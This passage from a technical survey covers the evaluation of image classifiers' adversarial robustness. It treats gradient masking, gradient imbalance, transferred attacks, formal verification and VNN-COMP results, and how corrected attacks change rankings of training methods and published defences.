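An attack can also fail when its gradient is accurate, far from zero and stable. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) traces one such failure to the two parts of the margin loss $z_s - z_t$, where $t$ is the correct class and $s$ the strongest wrong one. The attack can raise $z_s$ or lower $z_t$, but the two may require opposite changes to the same pixel. The attack then follows the part with the steeper slope, even if that part soon levels off.

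Their illustration has a single input at 0 and a budget of 2. Increasing the input lowers the correct logit quickly at first, so the margin loss pushes the input to +2, where the label is still correct. Decreasing the input raises the wrong logit slowly at first, but at −2 the classifier makes a mistake.

To measure the imbalance, they take only the pixels where the two parts disagree. Let $r_1$ be the summed absolute gradient of the margin loss over the pixels where $z_s$ has the steeper slope, and $r_2$ the same sum where $z_t$ does. The gradient imbalance ratio is

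$$\text{GIR} = \max\Big\{\frac{r_1}{r_2},\; \frac{r_2}{r_1}\Big\}$$

A high ratio is a warning but doesn't predict how far accuracy is overstated, because the balance can change during the attack.

Their remedy, the Margin Decomposition (MD) attack, uses only one part of the margin loss for the first 20 of its 100 steps, raising $z_s$ in one restart and lowering $z_t$ in the next. The remaining 80 steps use the full margin loss. Xie, Zheng and colleagues later used a similar two-stage scheme with probabilities instead of logits.

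Label smoothing, a common training technique, can cause the imbalance. It trains the network to give the correct class less than full probability and to spread the rest evenly over the other classes, which flattens the slopes of the wrong logits. Ma and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 without any defence, and PGD at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. With strong label smoothing, accuracy was 10.86 percent under PGD but zero under MD, so the entire PGD figure was an overestimate.

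This matters for Lee and Chandrakasan's claim about ordinary networks, because label smoothing is not normally a defence. Near-zero loss is an unlikely explanation here, because a smoothing strength of 0.5 trains the network towards giving the correct class a probability of only about one half.

Random restarts lower the measured accuracy very little. The table gives accuracy in percent for four published defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The runs with 100 restarts used only 1,000 randomly chosen test images.

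| Defence | PGD, 40 steps | PGD, 100 restarts of 400 steps | MD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation | 72.48 | 70.70 | 45.07 | 36.46 |
| Feature scattering | 68.64 | 64.10 | 42.16 | 36.65 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 59.86 | 56.00 | 39.91 | 34.19 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 60.95 | 64.08 | 39.39 | 36.61 |

Even with up to 40,000 back-propagations per image, accuracy was at most about 4.5 points lower than under 40-step PGD. In the last row it was higher, possibly because the restarts ran on a smaller set of images.

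The usual symptoms of masking were absent too. On all four defences, PGD was stronger than FGSM, perturbations from another network worked poorly, random sampling found no adversarial examples that PGD had missed, and an attack with no limit on perturbation size always succeeded.

Using the runner-up label does not reliably fix the imbalance. When the network is confident about an image, the runner-up loss follows the gradient of $z_s - z_t$, the direction that the imbalance spoils. A network trained with label smoothing gives the correct class a lower probability, so the runner-up loss gives $z_t$ less weight than $z_s$. If the correct class has probability 0.55 and each of the other nine has 0.05, the weights are 0.55 on $z_t$ and 0.95 on $z_s$. This might reduce the imbalance somewhat, but neither study tested it.

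AutoAttack does work on models with imbalanced gradients. Ma and colleagues combined MD with three other attacks, and the accuracy left by the combination was never more than 0.4 points below AutoAttack's on any of the 17 defences they tested. Much of AutoAttack's success here seems to come from trying several target classes. On the adversarial interpolation model, untargeted DLR left 52.87 percent accuracy and targeted DLR left 37.53 percent. Imbalanced gradients are therefore a serious problem for PGD and for small cascades built on it, but a minor one for an evaluator with enough compute to run AutoAttack.

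### A front end that defeats AutoAttack

AutoAttack can fail badly as well. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. The denoiser is a fully differentiable convolutional network with a skip connection from its input to its output. They froze the classifier and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for one epoch or less, at a learning rate of around $10^{-6}$.

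The combined network kept its clean accuracy and became very hard to attack through its gradients. PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered accuracy by only a few points. A variant of BPDA succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time against the same network, so the apparent robustness came from gradient masking. Boytsov and colleagues checked for numerical anomalies and found none. The effect appeared on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with several types of classifier.

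An evaluator would have seen no warning sign in the design, because it has no rounding step or other component known to destroy gradients, and researchers normally add skip connections to help gradients through a network. Lee and Chandrakasan also use BPDA, but only to replace the slopes of individual ReLU and pooling units. No one has tested whether that would be enough against this front end.

AutoAttack's two APGD attacks and FAB also did poorly against the front end. Square Attack was partly effective because it needs no gradients. Boytsov and colleagues defeated it simply by building three such networks and having the system pick one at random for every query, which kept the random search from detecting whether a change to the image had helped. On CIFAR-10, with an adversarially trained classifier behind each front end, accuracy was 90.8 percent under AutoAttack and 18.2 percent under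 an attack adapted to the design, so AutoAttack overstated accuracy by at least 72.6 points. With ordinary classifiers, accuracy under the adapted attack was close to zero.

RobustBench does not accept randomised models, but researchers can still run AutoAttack on one. The software then prints an easily missed warning and suggests its version for randomised models, which contains only gradient attacks. That version averages many gradients at each step, which reduces random noise but does not remove the gradient masking inside each network. Pintor and colleagues' indicator for unstable predictions would probably flag such an ensemble, but the fix they recommend is the same averaging.

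Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence. Boytsov and colleagues likewise regard automatic evaluation as a useful baseline, but argue that a claim of robustness also needs an adaptive attack designed with complete knowledge of the model. For their front end, that means attacking each network through a substitute gradient, then dealing with the random choice between networks.

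## Checking the corrected figures against transferred attacks and verified bounds

The cascade of corrected attacks relies on the target network's own gradients. If the attacks miss adversarial examples because of a gradient problem that no correction fixes, the final figure is still too high. Transferred attacks and verification can check the figure without relying on those gradients. A transferred attack uses perturbations from a different network, while verification can prove that an image has no adversarial example within the budget.

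### Transferred attacks

In a transferred attack, the evaluator computes the perturbations on a surrogate network trained on the same data as the target. On the Simple network, FGSM was more successful with the surrogate's gradients than with the target's own, which is a sign of gradient masking.

High accuracy under a transferred attack is weak evidence of robustness. Perturbations often fail to carry over, and the surrogate's own gradients may be faulty. Lee and Chandrakasan tested seven WideResNet-28s trained on CIFAR-10 with different forms of regularisation. They ran PGD at 4/255 on each network and tried the perturbations on the other six. They then repeated the attack with the surrogate's logits divided by 10. With the unregularised network as surrogate, the targets had these accuracies in percent:

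| Training of the target | Plain PGD on the surrogate | Logits divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 22.57 | 9.54 |
| Increasing weight decay | 19.28 | 7.92 |
| Orthonormal regularisation | 28.04 | 13.99 |
| Spectral normalisation (limits how far each layer can stretch its input) | 77.51 | 74.78 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 80.28 | 75.61 |
| Adversarial training | 81.34 | 81.12 |

The targets are the same in both columns, so the network with weight decay seemed to withstand the transferred attack on 13 percent more of the test images only because the surrogate's gradients were poor. The gradients were probably poor because the loss was near zero, although it is unclear from the appendix whether the corrected attack also used substitute slopes for ReLU.

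An inflated transfer result can hide the problem the evaluator is looking for. The unregularised network has an accuracy of 21.90 percent under FGSM with its own gradients. The best plain transferred attack left it at 25.37 percent, which gives no reason to doubt the FGSM figure. After the logits were rescaled, perturbations from the network with orthonormal regularisation reduced accuracy to 12.26 percent, so FGSM had overestimated robust accuracy by at least 9.64 points. Because the transferred attack was iterated and FGSM takes a single step, this comparison shows that the FGSM figure was inflated but does not prove that the FGSM gradient was faulty.

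PGD with the target's own gradients passed the check, leaving each of the seven networks with an accuracy at least 6 points lower than any transferred attack did. This is only modest reassurance, because the transferred attacks were much weaker.

Training the surrogate with weight decay does not remove the problem. Among Simple networks of five different widths, all trained with weight decay, rescaling lowered the accuracy under transferred attacks by 3.07 to 6.27 points. When a WideResNet with weight decay served as the surrogate for Simple-BN, rescaling lowered accuracy from 62.15 to 45.60 percent. With adversarially trained surrogates, rescaling lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, but the perturbations hardly transferred, and the unregularised WideResNet still classified 81.34 percent of images correctly. It is better to use several surrogates and correct the attack on each.

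The best correction for transferred attacks also differs from the one for direct attacks. Lee and Chandrakasan found that attacks using rescaled logits transferred better than those using the runner-up label. The surrogate's runner-up may be a different class from the target model's, whereas rescaling pushes the image towards several wrong classes at once.

Corrected starting points transferred poorly, usually changing accuracy by less than a point. The direction in which the surrogate's gradient changes fastest may differ for the target. With an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 and the network with increasing weight decay as surrogate, correcting for near-zero loss and switching lowered the other networks' accuracy by 2.90 points on average, and the Eigen start lowered it by another 0.88. With the unregularised surrogate, the same two corrections lowered it by 11.16 points.

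All seven WideResNets started training from identical weights. This probably made their perturbations transfer more easily than they would between unrelated networks.

### Deciding whether an image has an adversarial example

Verification can determine whether an image is robust when every attack on it fails. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) express this question for one image as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. The constraints keep each pixel within the budget, describe every layer of the network, and require some wrong logit to exceed the correct one. Any solution is an adversarial example. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the image is robust. The program uses the logits directly, without softmax or a loss, so near-zero loss cannot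 affect it.

ReLU is the only difficult part in a network without max pooling. Let $u$ be a unit's pre-activation, $h$ its output, and $L$ and $U$ lower and upper limits on $u$ over the whole $\varepsilon$-ball, with $L < 0 < U$. A variable $a$ records whether the unit is on:

$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge u, \quad h \le U a, \quad h \le u - L(1 - a), \quad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

If $a = 0$, the first and third constraints force $h$ to be 0. If $a = 1$, the second and fourth force $h$ to equal $u$. Max pooling needs one such variable for each value in a window.

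The one-pixel network on which FGSM failed is an example. Its pixel starts at 0.50, its unit turns on above 0.51, the correct logit is 1, and the wrong logit is 100 times the unit's output. With a budget of 8/255, setting $a = 0$ turns the unit off and makes the wrong logit 0, so there is no solution. Setting $a = 1$ allows a wrong logit of up to 2.14, and any permitted pixel value above 0.52 is a solution. With a budget of 4/255, the pixel cannot exceed 0.516 and the wrong logit cannot exceed 0.57, so neither setting has a solution and the image is provably robust at that budget.

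A network with $n$ ReLU units could require the solver to examine $2^n$ on-off settings, but most units stay on or stay off throughout the ball and need no on-off variable. In one of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks, which has 48,064 ReLUs, an average of only 312 per image could switch. The solver also saves work by first allowing $a$ to take any value between 0 and 1, which gives an ordinary linear program. If the linear program has no solution, the solver can discard all the corresponding on-off settings together.

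*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) describes an early exact verifier that could take a few hours to check a single input to a network with 300 hidden units. Tjeng and colleagues' verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster and handled a network of more than 100,000 units.

Their method is complete, meaning that it decides every image given enough time. Incomplete verifiers are faster because they check a larger, simpler set of outputs that includes every output the network can produce. If none of those outputs gives a wrong label, the image is robust; otherwise, it stays undecided.

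### Measuring the overestimation exactly

Comparing two attacks shows only the smallest amount by which the weaker one overestimates robust accuracy. When a complete verifier decides every test image, it gives robust accuracy itself, and subtracting that from adversarial accuracy gives the exact overestimation. Tjeng and colleagues achieved this for one small convolutional architecture trained on MNIST for four different $L_\infty$ budgets. They reported error rates, which convert to these accuracies in percent:

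| Budget | Accuracy under PGD | Robust accuracy | Overestimation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89 | 95.62 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 90.46 | 89.32 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 77.30 | 74.21 | 3.09 |
| 0.4 | 60.78 | 51.02 | 9.76 |

The overestimation grew with the budget, although each row describes a separately trained network. PGD was also much more likely to miss an adversarial example when the nearest one lay close to the edge of the budget, in which case only a small part of the ball contains any.

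Lee and Chandrakasan used the same approach to test their corrections on four networks trained to be provably robust. They trained and verified MNIST-A themselves, and took the other three networks and their bounds from earlier work. They gave plain and corrected PGD five attempts each, with 50 back-propagations on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10. In the next table, the first three columns of figures are accuracies in percent, and the last two are calculated from the published results.

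| Network and budget | Verified lower bound | Plain PGD | Corrected PGD | Share of gap closed | Overestimation left (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-A, 0.4 | 52.40 | 54.96 | 54.09 | 34% | 1.69 |
| MNIST-B, 0.3 | 75.81 | 78.96 | 77.35 | 51% | 1.47 to 1.54 |
| CIFAR-A, 2/255 | 49.80 | 51.76 | 51.18 | 30% | 1.02 to 1.38 |
| CIFAR-B, 8/255 | 22.40 | 23.49 | 22.86 | 58% | 0.15 to 0.46 |

The verified bound is exact only for MNIST-A. On the other networks, the solver ran out of time on some images, so part of the gap between the corrected PGD accuracy and the bound may come from robust images that it failed to certify. But Tjeng and colleagues also counted the images for which they found adversarial examples, which gives an upper limit on robust accuracy. For MNIST-B, robust accuracy must lie between 75.81 and 75.88 percent, so uncertified robust images can account for at most 0.07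 points of the remaining gap. The corresponding limits are 0.36 points for CIFAR-A and 0.31 for CIFAR-B. So corrected PGD still overestimated robust accuracy by more than a point on three of the four networks. Lee and Chandrakasan acknowledge that there may be further causes, or better corrections for the three they identified.

For the MNIST networks, they attribute most of the effect to switching, and for the CIFAR-10 networks, to near-zero loss. Near-zero loss is a doubtful explanation for CIFAR-B, which correctly labels only 27 percent of clean images and is unlikely to be very confident about many of them. Using the runner-up label may have helped there by concentrating the attack on one wrong class. Each run used only 10 back-propagations, so a longer attack might also have closed part of the CIFAR-10 gap.

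The plain attack's settings affect how much correction the accuracy figure needs. On MNIST-B, plain PGD left 80.30 percent accuracy in Tjeng and colleagues' evaluation but 78.96 percent in Lee and Chandrakasan's. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, the two teams' plain results agree to within 0.01 percentage points.

These four networks are a narrow test because their training minimised a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss, which tends to leave few units that can switch. Tjeng and colleagues compared this kind of training with PGD adversarial training on two networks of identical architecture, at a budget of 0.1 on MNIST. On average, 121 units could switch in the network trained on the bound, and 546 in the PGD-trained network. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image for the first network and 136 seconds for the second, and it left 3 percent of the images undecided for the second. A gradient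 attack may therefore have more trouble with other networks than it had with these four.

Corrected PGD already reduces accuracy to zero or almost zero for many conventionally trained networks, so verifying them is unnecessary. Verification would be most informative for adversarially trained networks, where many images survive every attack, but Lee and Chandrakasan did not verify any of these networks.

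### The reach of verifiers in 2025 and 2026

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares verifiers on equal-cost hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams and 24 benchmarks.

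The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates linear upper and lower bounds on each layer's outputs. When the bounds are too loose to decide an image, it splits the problem into cases, such as a ReLU being on or off, and tightens the bounds in each. Graphics processors can handle many cases at once. The tool decided 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems (94 percent), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This success rate does not carry over to arbitrary image classifiers, because the benchmarks include many small control networks and their proposers chose problems to suit the time limits.

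Parameter counts are a poor guide to what a verifier can prove. The benchmarks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet use residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. One benchmark contains VGG-16, with 138 million, but some of its 18 problems allow changes to only a single pixel. The two vision transformers in the competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters each and are still difficult to verify. The images in their benchmark were chosen because PGD failed on them with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts and a simple bound could not prove robustness either.

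Ladner and colleagues also give results for whole test sets. The networks in the table are convolutional and were trained to be easier to verify. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 images per network. The last column counts every undecided image as robust. All figures are percentages of the test set.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided | Highest possible robust accuracy |
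|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 | 72.62 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 | 74.61 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 | 36.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 | 35.92 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 | 30.17 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 | 32.36 |

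These are large improvements on CIFAR-A and CIFAR-B, whose verified bounds were 49.80 and 22.40 percent at the same two budgets. Better training and better verifiers probably both contributed.

The remaining gap is too wide for some comparisons. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier proved robustness for 5.76 percentage points more images on the narrower network than on the wider one. But the wider network has more than twice as many undecided images and could be the more robust of the two. A verified lower bound understates the robustness of networks that are hard to verify, so ranking models by it can be misleading, just as ranking them by adversarial accuracy can.

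### Rounding errors in proofs

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it used exact arithmetic, but computers run both the network and the verifier in limited precision. Rounding inside the verifier could make a bound slightly too tight and produce a false proof. Even a correct proof about exact arithmetic may not hold for the network when it runs on a particular computer, because software can add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different logits.

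Earlier VNN-COMP rules accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues required the perturbed input to satisfy its limits exactly and recomputed the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output met the conditions only to within $10^{-4}$, the tool still earned full points, but the organisers did not use that result to overrule another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference computation also rounds, so an input extremely close to the decision boundary may have no answer that holds for every implementation.

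Such errors should matter only for images whose worst-case margin is tiny. They would probably change verified accuracy very little on an ordinary test set, but the competition did not measure how many proofs rounding invalidates. The effect could be much larger for a network designed to exploit rounding. Calculating bounds that allow for every rounding error can rule out false proofs. The developers of PyRAT, the third-placed tool, claim this kind of soundness when it runs on an ordinary processor, but not when it runs on a graphics processor.

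Programming errors also cause wrong answers. The organisers counted 94 incorrect or unsupported results from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and 1 from α,β-CROWN. Agate had 955, which its developer blames on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second and was built with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had none. These counts combine false proofs with faulty counterexamples, but only false proofs can make a verified lower bound too high.

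A false proof is usually detected only if another tool finds an adversarial example. The competition therefore includes problems with known answers. One benchmark encodes 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, as ReLU networks. Another contains networks with planted counterexamples that are hard for PGD to find. In the longer term, the organisers want to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

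## How the corrections change comparisons between models and defences

Most evaluators measure adversarial accuracy in order to compare networks, for instance to find out whether a training method or a wider architecture improves robustness. If an attack overestimated every network's accuracy by the same amount, the comparison would still come out right. Let $a$ be a network's adversarial accuracy, $r$ its robust accuracy and $o = a - r$ the overestimation. For two networks A and B,

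$$a_A - a_B = (r_A - r_B) + (o_A - o_B)$$

The measured difference in adversarial accuracy between A and B is off by $o_A - o_B$, where $o_A$ and $o_B$ are the amounts by which each accuracy is overestimated. If A is more robust, B will still seem better whenever $o_B - o_A$ exceeds A's real lead.

Such a reversal occurs in Lee and Chandrakasan's results for two WideResNet-28s trained on CIFAR-10, one without regularisation and one with an input-gradient penalty. The penalty adds the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels to the training objective, so that the loss changes slowly around each image. Under plain PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5, accuracy was 21.47 percent for the unregularised network and 19.55 percent for the penalised one. After the corrections, it was 0.01 percent (one of 10,000 test images) for the unregularised network and 19.51 percent for the penalised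 one.

Both corrected figures are still upper bounds. The unregularised network's robust accuracy is at most 0.01 percent, but the penalised network's could be far below 19.51 percent. A verifier could confirm that the penalised network has the higher robust accuracy by proving just two of its test images robust.

### Seven training methods on one architecture

Lee and Chandrakasan compared seven ways of training the WideResNet-28. Each cell in the table gives accuracy in percent under the plain attack, then under the corrected attacks, with nine back-propagations per PGD run. The $L_2$ entries for adversarial training come from a separate network, trained on $L_2$ perturbations, with a clean accuracy of 83.07 percent.

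| Training | Clean | FGSM, $L_\infty$, 4/255 | PGD, $L_\infty$, 4/255 | PGD, $L_2$, 0.5 | PGD, $L_2$, 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 91.65 | 21.90 → 5.94 | 0.02 → 0 | 21.47 → 0.01 | 15.20 → 0 |
| Weight decay | 93.64 | 31.47 → 20.31 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0 → 0 |
| Increasing weight decay | 91.52 | 47.83 → 36.46 | 1.85 → 0.63 | 2.79 → 0.75 | 0.92 → 0.09 |
| Spectral normalisation | 87.34 | 31.50 → 9.86 | 7.50 → 2.25 | 21.52 → 4.45 | 18.72 → 0.03 |
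| Orthonormal regularisation | 93.47 | 27.19 → 13.25 | 0.03 → 0.01 | 0.15 → 0.02 | 0.05 → 0 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.75 | 24.93 → 23.18 | 12.80 → 12.79 | 19.55 → 19.51 | 1.90 → 1.16 |
| Adversarial training | 82.67 | 67.62 → 66.46 | 65.58 → 64.82 | 65.56 → 64.98 | 47.23 → 46.31 |

Adversarial training has the lowest clean accuracy but the highest accuracy in all four attack columns, and the corrections reduce it only slightly. Spectral normalisation ranks second under plain PGD at both $L_2$ budgets, but most of its lead over the lower-ranked methods is due to overestimation. At a budget of 1.0, the corrections reduce its accuracy from 18.72 to 0.03 percent.

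The reversal between the unregularised and penalised networks is larger at this budget than at 0.5. Under plain PGD, the unregularised network has 15.20 percent accuracy and the penalised one has 1.90 percent, but the corrected attacks reduce the unregularised network's accuracy to zero. The corrected $L_2$ attacks leave negligible accuracy at a budget of 0.5 both with and without weight decay, whereas the plain $L_2$ figures are 21.47 percent without it and 0.07 percent with it, which would suggest that weight decay ruins robustness.

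Under PGD at 4/255 in $L_\infty$, the corrections hardly change the ranking. Plain PGD had already broken almost every image on the weaker networks, so there was little overestimation to distort the order. With the same number of back-propagations, PGD thus gave a roughly correct ranking in $L_\infty$ but a badly wrong one in the other norm.

FGSM is an unreliable way to rank these networks even after correction. Under corrected FGSM, the network trained with increasing weight decay has an adversarial accuracy of 36.46 percent, compared with 23.18 percent for the one trained with an input-gradient penalty. Under corrected PGD, these figures fall to 0.63 and 12.79 percent, so the network with the input-gradient penalty is probably more robust.

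Lee and Chandrakasan write that the corrections generally matter less at smaller budgets. The unregularised network under PGD in $L_2$ is an exception. At a budget of 0.3, the corrections lower its accuracy from 26.29 to 0.83 percent, a larger drop than at 0.5 or 1.0. When the corrected accuracy is close to zero, nearly all of the uncorrected accuracy is overestimation, and the uncorrected accuracy is highest at small budgets.

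### The same methods on other networks

The next table gives the corresponding PGD results at 4/255 in $L_\infty$ for other architectures and for SVHN. Simple-BN has no separate result for spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10 because spectral normalisation replaces batch normalisation.

| Training | CIFAR-10, Simple | CIFAR-10, Simple-BN | SVHN, Simple-BN | SVHN, WideResNet-28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
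| No regularisation | 2.55 → 1.58 | 6.26 → 0.07 | 2.80 → 2.38 | 4.06 → 3.65 |
| Weight decay | 3.40 → 3.08 | 0.13 → 0.01 | 4.57 → 4.64 | 8.71 → 7.31 |
| Increasing weight decay | 3.29 → 3.20 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 6.51 → 6.33 | 13.86 → 12.14 |
| Spectral normalisation | 13.32 → 13.20 | – | 22.83 → 22.50 | 22.05 → 21.97 |
| Orthonormal regularisation | 5.12 → 5.21 | 0.07 → 0.06 | 1.72 → 1.66 | 5.78 → 4.87 |
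| Input-gradient penalty | 14.91 → 14.84 | 15.02 → 15.00 | 25.52 → 24.99 | 35.49 → 35.13 |
| Adversarial training | 53.48 → 52.19 | 56.48 → 55.43 | 63.41 → 61.95 | 75.58 → 74.47 |

Spectral normalisation lost 5.25 points on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, but only 0.12 on the Simple network and 0.08 on the SVHN WideResNet. The architecture may explain part of this. Spectral normalisation is supposed to stop each layer from amplifying differences between inputs, but Lee and Chandrakasan left the convolutions on the WideResNet's shortcut connections unconstrained. Each residual block also adds its input to its output, which can double a difference even if neither part amplifies it. The network can therefore still produce large margins. The architecture cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the SVHN network has the same one and hardly changed.

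Adversarial training lost more points than any other method on the Simple network (1.29) and the SVHN Simple-BN (1.46). But far more of its images had survived the original attacks, and the corrected attacks broke only about 2.4 percent of them.

Correction barely changed the measured accuracy of models trained with the input-gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but lowered it by about 6 points on TinyImageNet. Lee and Chandrakasan trained WideResNet-50s on TinyImageNet with two strengths of the penalty and attacked them at 2/255. Accuracy fell from 14.52 to 8.66 percent with the stronger penalty, from 12.94 to 6.68 with the weaker one, and from 8.50 to 5.30 with no regularisation. The ranking stayed the same, but the stronger penalty's lead over no regularisation shrank from 6.02 to 3.36 points.

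These results show that evaluators cannot correct adversarial accuracy by subtracting a fixed amount for each training method. The overestimation measured for spectral normalisation on one network, for example, cannot be subtracted from the accuracy of another. Some of the corrected differences are also uncertain. On SVHN, the WideResNet trained with increasing weight decay is still 8.49 points more accurate after correction than the one trained without regularisation. But on CIFAR-10, attacks on networks trained with increasing weight decay needed many more iterations than these runs allow, so a longer attack might shrink that difference.

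### Network width

Several studies found that wider networks have higher adversarial accuracy under FGSM or PGD. To test whether weak attacks exaggerate the effect, Lee and Chandrakasan trained Simple networks on CIFAR-10 with width factors from 1 to 16 and constant weight decay. Under plain PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 1.0, the widest network's adversarial accuracy was 10.14 points higher than the narrowest's. Correcting for near-zero loss and switching reduced the gap to 0.41 points.

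This was the most extreme case, and the wider networks kept more of their advantage under other attacks. The small corrected difference is also weak evidence against width, because the budget was large. At the same budget, corrected PGD reduced the accuracy of an unregularised Simple network with a width factor of 4 to 0.03 percent. If the networks in the width study had similarly little accuracy left, no large difference could have appeared between them. A smaller budget that left both networks with some accuracy would be a better test.

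The difference in measured adversarial accuracy between narrow and wide networks also depends on the dataset. Under plain attacks, it was up to about 25 points on CIFAR-10 and about 6 on SVHN. Some wide SVHN networks did worse than narrow ones, and in those cases the corrections could increase the difference. On TinyImageNet, the two VGG-11 variants resembled the CIFAR-10 networks, while width made little difference to the WideResNet-50.

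*Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) suggests that failed attacks may explain why earlier studies of network size contradicted each other. Its experiments therefore check whether the attack worked properly on each network. In these experiments, over-parameterised networks were more robust than smaller ones.

RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack instead of nine-step PGD, allows a narrower comparison of adversarially trained networks by width. Three of the methods it lists for CIFAR-10 have entries for both WideResNet-34-10 and WideResNet-34-20, which has the same depth and twice the width.

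| Method | Width 10 | Width 20 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable boundary guided training | 52.86 | 53.57 | 0.71 |
| Low temperature distillation | 56.94 | 57.71 | 0.77 |
| Data filtering | 57.30 | 58.09 | 0.79 |

Each doubling of the width added about three quarters of a point when the rest of the training was the same.

Model size can matter much more when depth increases as well. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 preprint, has four entries that use a million synthetic training images. Accuracy rises from 56.66 percent for a ResNet-18 to 60.73 for a WideResNet-28-10 and 64.20 for a WideResNet-70-16. Increasing depth alone to 106 layers adds only another 0.38 points.

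### Pruning

Pruning removes weights to make a network smaller. Lee and Chandrakasan started with a WideResNet-28 with a width factor of 10, trained on CIFAR-10. In each of nine cycles, they removed the smallest quarter of the remaining convolutional weights and trained the network for another 10 epochs. This left 7.5 percent of the weights. They ran the experiment once with weight decay and once without, and attacked the networks with PGD under an $L_2$ budget.

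As pruning shrank the network, accuracy under plain PGD fell by more than 25 points without weight decay but rose by 3.5 points with it. An evaluator could have concluded from the first result that pruning destroys robustness, and from the second that it improves robustness while saving memory. After the corrections, accuracy fell by less than 1 point without weight decay and rose by less than 0.4 points with it.

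The two errors had different causes. Without weight decay, the original dense network had a near-zero loss on many images, which made plain PGD fail. Pruning reduced this problem, so the attack worked better on the smaller network. With weight decay, the additional training applied the decay for about 90 more epochs, and PGD then needed more iterations, as it does after excessive weight decay. Starting the attack from a better point removed most of that overestimation.

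Lee and Chandrakasan conclude that pruning did not significantly affect adversarial accuracy on these networks. The experiment without weight decay probably can't support a stronger claim, because a conventionally trained network has so little robustness for pruning to reduce. A narrower WideResNet-28 without regularisation had an accuracy of 0.01 percent under corrected PGD at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5.

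A network that starts out robust is a better test. On RobustBench, a WideResNet-28-10 compressed with HYDRA, a method for pruning adversarially trained networks, has an accuracy of 57.14 percent. An uncompressed network of the same architecture, from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, has 59.53 percent. Both used extra training data. The comparison is not controlled, since the two may differ in more than the pruning, but the gap hardly depends on the attack. It is 2.39 points on RobustBench and was 2.07 points under PGD with cross-entropy in Yu and Xu's evaluation.

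In *Adversarial Pruning*, Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) surveyed methods that aim to shrink a network while preserving its robustness. They found that the methods' complicated designs made them hard to compare fairly and that the existing experiments had limitations, so they re-evaluated the methods on a common benchmark.

### Published defences

The same distortion affects defences proposed specifically for robustness. Yu and Xu ran PGD for 100 iterations on 19 published CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in $L_\infty$, changing only the loss. The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of them. MIFPE, their own loss, rescales the logits by the current margin. The last column gives the lowest accuracy they knew of from RobustBench.

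| Defence | Cross-entropy | Carlini-Wagner | MIFPE | Lowest known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 40.06 | 39.77 |
| Unlabelled data | 61.60 | 60.47 | 59.72 | 59.53 |
| Misclassification-aware training | 61.60 | 58.03 | 56.88 | 56.29 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43 | 55.35 | 53.85 | 53.74 |
| HYDRA | 59.53 | 58.21 | 57.38 | 57.14 |
| Pre-training | 57.07 | 56.27 | 55.10 | 54.92 |
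| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 53.22 | 53.08 |
| YOPO | 46.05 | 47.02 | 45.19 | 44.83 |

Neural level sets has the highest accuracy of all 19 models under cross-entropy and the lowest under MIFPE. It therefore changes places with each of the other 18. Among the remaining models, three pairs change order:

- HYDRA overtakes misclassification-aware training.
- HYDRA overtakes hypersphere embedding.
- Pre-training overtakes hypersphere embedding.

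Of the 171 possible pairs, 21 reverse order. There is also one tied pair that separates: the model trained with unlabelled data and the one trained with misclassification-aware training go from an exact tie to a difference of 2.84 points.

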